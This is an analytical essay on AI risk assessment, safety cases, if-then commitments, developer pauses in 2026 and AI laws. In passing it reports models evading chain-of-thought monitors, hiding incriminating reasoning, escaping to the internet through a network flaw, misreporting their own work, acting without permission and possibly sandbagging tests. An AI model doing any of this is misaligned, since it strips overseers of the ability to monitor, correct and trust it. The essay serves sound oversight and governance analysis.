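Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to make such omissions less likely. They point out that an engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network has no comparable parts. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Their method therefore has assessors work through what a system can do, what it knows, what access it has and which parts of society it might affect, rather than start with familiar scenarios. The assessors trace possible harms forward from the system's abilities and backward from the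 damage. They consider harms that could result from what the system does very well, as well as from what it might do badly.

Working backward also helps with dangers that nobody foresaw. A fault tree that starts with "the hospital loses its records" leads analysts to the unprotected backup, whether a criminal, an AI agent or a careless employee causes the loss. They can find this weakness without having thought of every possible cause.

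### Checking a model without a catastrophe

Actuaries can check a model of flood damage against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, and that its purpose is to avoid the events that would test it.

The problem is less severe for ordinary harms. One hospital would have to wait decades to learn whether it loses its records 0.1 or 0.4 times a year. But a thousand similar hospitals should lose them about 100 times a year in the first case and 400 in the second, so one year of data could show which rate is right. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for numerical forecasts. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays the same, everyone can see that something is wrong, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute.

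In practice, the records are poor because many victims never report attacks and incident databases often don't show whether the attackers used AI. As more criminals use AI, analysts will also find it harder to establish what they could have done without it.

Analysts can test parts of a model separately. For example, researchers can give some novices access to an AI system and compare their success at a hacking task with that of novices without access. Such an experiment could check the claim that AI doubles the chance of getting into a network, though it couldn't show how many people will try. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the total risk estimate changes. If the conclusion stays the same across an input's plausible range, an error within that range matters little. But even if the conclusion holds for every input, the model may omit the most important danger.

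Replacing human experts with AI creates another problem. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how AI could help attackers, and used the same model's score on Cybench to represent the best AI available. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might bias such estimates in ways that are hard to detect, especially when there are few real outcomes to check them against.

### More detail, less accuracy

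A diagram with dozens of steps can look more scientific than a rough guess while being less accurate. If an analyst replaces three inputs with ten, and each is still uncertain by a factor of 3, the uncertainty of the result rises from a factor of 7 to 32. The extra detail is worthwhile only if it makes the inputs easier to estimate. If the analyst knew all ten to within a factor of 1.5, the result would be uncertain by a factor of less than 4.

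Wisakanto and colleagues avoid some of the false precision by asking assessors to choose broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, for the likelihood and severity of each harm. Their workbook combines the bands into a report card and records the reasons for each choice. Bands are easier to fill in honestly, but two nearly equal risks can land in different bands, and a safeguard that halves a risk may not change its band. Still, leaving out numbers altogether would make the guesses harder to criticise.

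### Which decisions a model can support

A risk model is most useful for comparing safeguards. Keeping the hospital's backup offline would prevent about 80% of the losses, while training that reduced successful break-ins by a quarter would prevent 25%. If they cost the same, the hospital should buy the offline backup first, whether criminals attack five times a year or 100. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

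The model can also show whether a safeguard is worth its cost, if the answer is the same across the whole range of estimates. Suppose each loss of the records costs $1 million. With AI-assisted attackers, the offline backup would save about $320,000 a year on the central estimate, and between $44,000 and $2.3 million once the uncertainty is included. At $20,000 a year, the backup is clearly worth buying, because even the lowest estimate of the savings is higher than that. At $500,000 a year, the hospital would need a better estimate, and the model can show which input to study first.

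Showing that a system is safe enough to release is much harder than showing that it is too dangerous. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate the harm from a new system, independent experts could audit the estimate, and regulators could compare it with a limit set in advance. The audit is essential because developers benefit from a low figure. But even an honest estimate leaves out the dangers that nobody thought of. An estimate well above the limit is a good reason to hold the system back, but if the estimate is below the limit, regulators still need evidence that the missing dangers are small, or fixed requirements that would contain the damage if they aren't.

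## The standards that laboratories and laws apply

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards to new models before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. Lawmakers have asked for less. They require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, but mostly let them decide how much risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence must be.

### The rule-out standard

Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that a dangerous capability is absent. Suppose testers ask a coding agent to break into 60 well-protected computers and it fails every time. If safeguards applied only to agents shown to be dangerous, the developer could release this one without safeguards. Under the rule-out standard, the developer has to ask how much the 60 failures prove. By the rule of three, 60 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 5%, and the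 agent might have done better with more time or better tools.

The rule-out standard puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves open how much proof is enough, so someone still has to decide whether the agent must fail 60 times or 6,000. It is much milder than Druzin and colleagues' demand for full understanding before sale, because a developer who can't rule out a capability may still release the model with safeguards. Requiring safeguards in that case makes sense when their burden is small compared with the possible harm, since the action threshold is then low.

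Anthropic applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it couldn't rule this out. It did rule out that the model had reached the next threshold, substantial help to state weapons programmes. In the September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again treated one weapons threshold as reached and the next as not reached.

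A developer needs only a reasonable doubt that a model is below a threshold to treat that threshold as reached. If the doubt is mistaken, users put up with some unnecessary safeguards. To conclude that a model is below the next threshold, the developer has to show that a capability is absent, and a mistake could leave people exposed to a danger that the safeguards weren't built for. Readers of a system card therefore have most reason to scrutinize a finding that a capability is absent, and to ask whether the testers tried to elicit the model's best performance and whether the model could have done badly on purpose.

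### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also promises safeguards during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

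On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of preliminary tests and on the advice of experts. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

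The evidence was much stronger by 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. Astra did far better than Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

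OpenAI thus took 25 days to go from being unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold to demonstrating that it had. If it had waited for the demonstration, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls. If the later tests had shown that Astra fell short, OpenAI could have lifted the new restrictions.

To release Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had to make the harder claim that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. At first, it let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced hacking work. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Despite this improvement, someone who made ten such attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt independently had the same chance of success. OpenAI therefore also relies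 on filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

The evidence about what Astra does without being told to is mixed too. Tests by OpenAI and by the AI Security Institute ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought (the written reasoning that monitors read) and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors, though OpenAI points out that it had instructed the model to do this.

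Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may wrongly flag customers' legitimate work as misuse, even when it is unrelated to security. When that happens, someone using ChatGPT may have to review what the model was doing, while a task that another company's software has sent to Astra stops.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether Astra met the definition, because a working attack on a browser is hard to dispute. The claim about safeguards would be much harder to check, partly because "sufficiently minimize" doesn't correspond to any particular probability of harm.

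### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have used safety cases and that the debate about using them for the most advanced AI has only recently begun. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so the developer doesn't have to show that it poses no risk at all.

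Suppose a hospital wants to let a coding agent work on its live records. Its safety case might look like this.

- The claim is that the agent has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of permanently destroying the records in the next year.
- The argument is that staff could restore any records the agent deleted, because it can't reach the offline backup.
- The evidence is an inspection that found no connection between the agent and the backup, and a monthly drill in which staff restore the records.

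Engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. If another hospital with the same arrangement had lost its records, that would count directly against the claim. If the drill restored only one department's files, the evidence would be weaker than it looked. The agent might also corrupt the records so slowly that every backup contained the errors before anyone noticed. The argument would then fail even if the evidence were accurate. The people who write a good safety case search for defeaters, answer the ones they can and record the rest.

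Researchers at Anthropic think it is probably impossible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. They want a safety case to be an argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A decision-maker could then compare that limit with her action threshold. But nobody can run enough tests to establish a very low limit directly, so the case would have to rely heavily on barriers such as the offline backup.

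A safety case for Astra would have had to address the attacks the model completed in the AI Security Institute's test, where the filters were off. OpenAI could reply that customers get the model with the filters on. The safety case would then depend on the filters and monitors, so Astra's ability to evade some monitors would become a more serious objection.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each new level of capability.

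The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should penalise models that cheat in training, and stop a training run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The programs that grade a model's work should not see its reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it was doing.

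According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case and any one of them to be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the training would be responsible for the safety case and for responding to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

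That automatic pause wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because staff did respond to the alert of 27 June but decided to let the test continue. A rule OpenAI adopted in August, which applies the rule-out standard to individual alerts, might have worked better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under this rule, when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

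The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI admits that the new requirements slow its releases.

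### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A manager can sign a 300-page safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett and colleagues argue that this is becoming more likely, because companies are in a hurry and AI systems can write documents that look coherent even if nobody has thought them through. In the past, people had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it.

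Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker should also write a short statement defending her claim to understand enough to decide. She has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of a wrong decision, and why she is considering this option rather than another. For each of these, she should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would change if some of the evidence were weak, raise objections, and say how to revise the case. She might have to defend it without help from an AI system, or find the mistake in a plausible argument that an AI system wrote.

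A hospital director deciding whether to approve an AI agent doesn't have to understand everything herself. If she relies on an expert, she says so and explains why she trusts him. She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on it. She may not know how the backup's encryption works, and that may not matter. But if the safety case assumes staff would notice within a week that the agent was corrupting records, and she doesn't know how long they would take, she has to find out, rely on someone who knows or refuse to approve the agent.

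Barrett and colleagues even give a role to vague unease. A decision-maker who feels that something is wrong with a safety case should look for awkward facts or dissenting experts that its authors left out. A safety case can be very persuasive because its authors defined the system so narrowly that the main danger fell outside it.

OpenAI's experience in July shows why such a check might help and how it could fail. When the company restarted its hacking exercises, the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood how significant the communication between agents was. If one of them had listed this as something he didn't understand, he would have had a reason to keep the exercises on pause. But people often don't know what they have failed to understand, so a useful list depends on good questioning. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for decision-makers but haven't tried them, so nobody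 knows whether people who pass make better decisions.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular step if a particular thing happens. A developer might promise that if its agent can copy itself to an outside computer, the developer will stop training until it has better security. People can agree on such a promise even if they disagree about how likely it is to be needed, as with the planned responses to warning signs that Bommasani and colleagues proposed.

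The big developers' safety policies consist largely of conditional promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in an early comparison that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards weren't good enough. These promises reduce the need for forecasts but don't remove it, because whoever chooses the conditions is predicting that they will be met early enough for people to respond before the harm occurs.

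Many of the triggers are vague. OpenAI promises to "slow or stop" work on systems that it "cannot sufficiently safeguard" when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. Two managers could both support this promise and disagree about whether it applied to Astra. Mengesha thinks companies have reasons to keep their commitments vague, since a precise trigger limits what they can do when a competitor is gaining on them. A precise trigger that is set badly can also raise false alarms, which make people want to relax the rule, or miss real problems, which lets harm build up. Some situations have no trigger. Mengesha's example is a model that escapes to an outside computer but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

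Competition is a more basic problem. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

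The threshold formula, p > C/(rL), shows that this isn't necessarily hypocritical. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a pause would do 20. If a joint pause by all the leading companies halved the risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe was above 4%. If one company pausing alone removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore support the joint pause and oppose the solitary one. But she should then work for the joint pause. A company that drops its own promise makes a joint pause harder to arrange, because its rivals have less reason to expect that it would stop.

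The companies have since taken some steps towards common rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before any model passed a limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. It left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

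OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is a less precise trigger than it appears. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. OpenAI calculated its published figures with its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. A rival could keep to the same numerical limit and build a considerably more capable model.

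### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its models several times without knowing how dangerous they were. The first case it described, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), was a model for long tasks that some of its staff were using. OpenAI says it paused access because the model failed in new ways that its tests before deployment had missed. It turned these failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. OpenAI learned that its earlier tests didn't resemble real work closely enough, and found that when models did better on tests based on real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use.

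The pauses in August were more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes them to the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra's other training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. Help Net Security reports that there were significant costs and delays to research, and that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The pauses let OpenAI test its defences before it resumed the largest run.

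On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find gaps in its defences first.

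OpenAI based its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on tests of the model itself. According to the Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI lost a product, but it hopes to train later models from the same base. It also learned that a newer model can behave worse than its predecessor, which is a good reason not to reuse one version's safety case for the next.

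All these decisions were fairly easy to reverse, which is the main argument for making them on incomplete evidence. Suppose a year of training is worth 100 units. An 11-day pause then loses about 3 units, or somewhat more if competitors catch up. If another escape would do 300 units of harm, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by at least a percentage point. Nobody has published figures for the actual losses, though OpenAI says it stopped without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

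OpenAI restricted Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, but it stopped training in September only after a model had escaped. Its pauses therefore don't prove that it acts early enough, and a break-in at another company, unlike a pause, can't be undone.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Those that sign promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, to allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also explain this judgement to the EU's AI Office and describe foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer hold, which is close to providing a safety case with a list of defeaters.

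The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term, and experts disagree on what the state of the art is. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers' safety practices often don't fit established risk management methods. Two developers could therefore follow the Code in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

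California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company doesn't have to prove that its model is safe, but it breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

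SB 53 can turn a company's if-then commitments into legal duties. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

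| Standard | Who has to show something | What they have to show | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | That the risks are acceptable by their own criteria | With a safety margin, but no set probability |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | That they published a framework and followed it | No required level of confidence that a model is safe |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Much the same as in California | As in California |
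| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | That its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from High and Critical models | No set probability |

None of these laws contains a rule-out standard like the one OpenAI applied to Astra on 7 August. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how it complies with the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework also includes practices the law doesn't require. A state may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, even if that promise is the one that would make the company stop.
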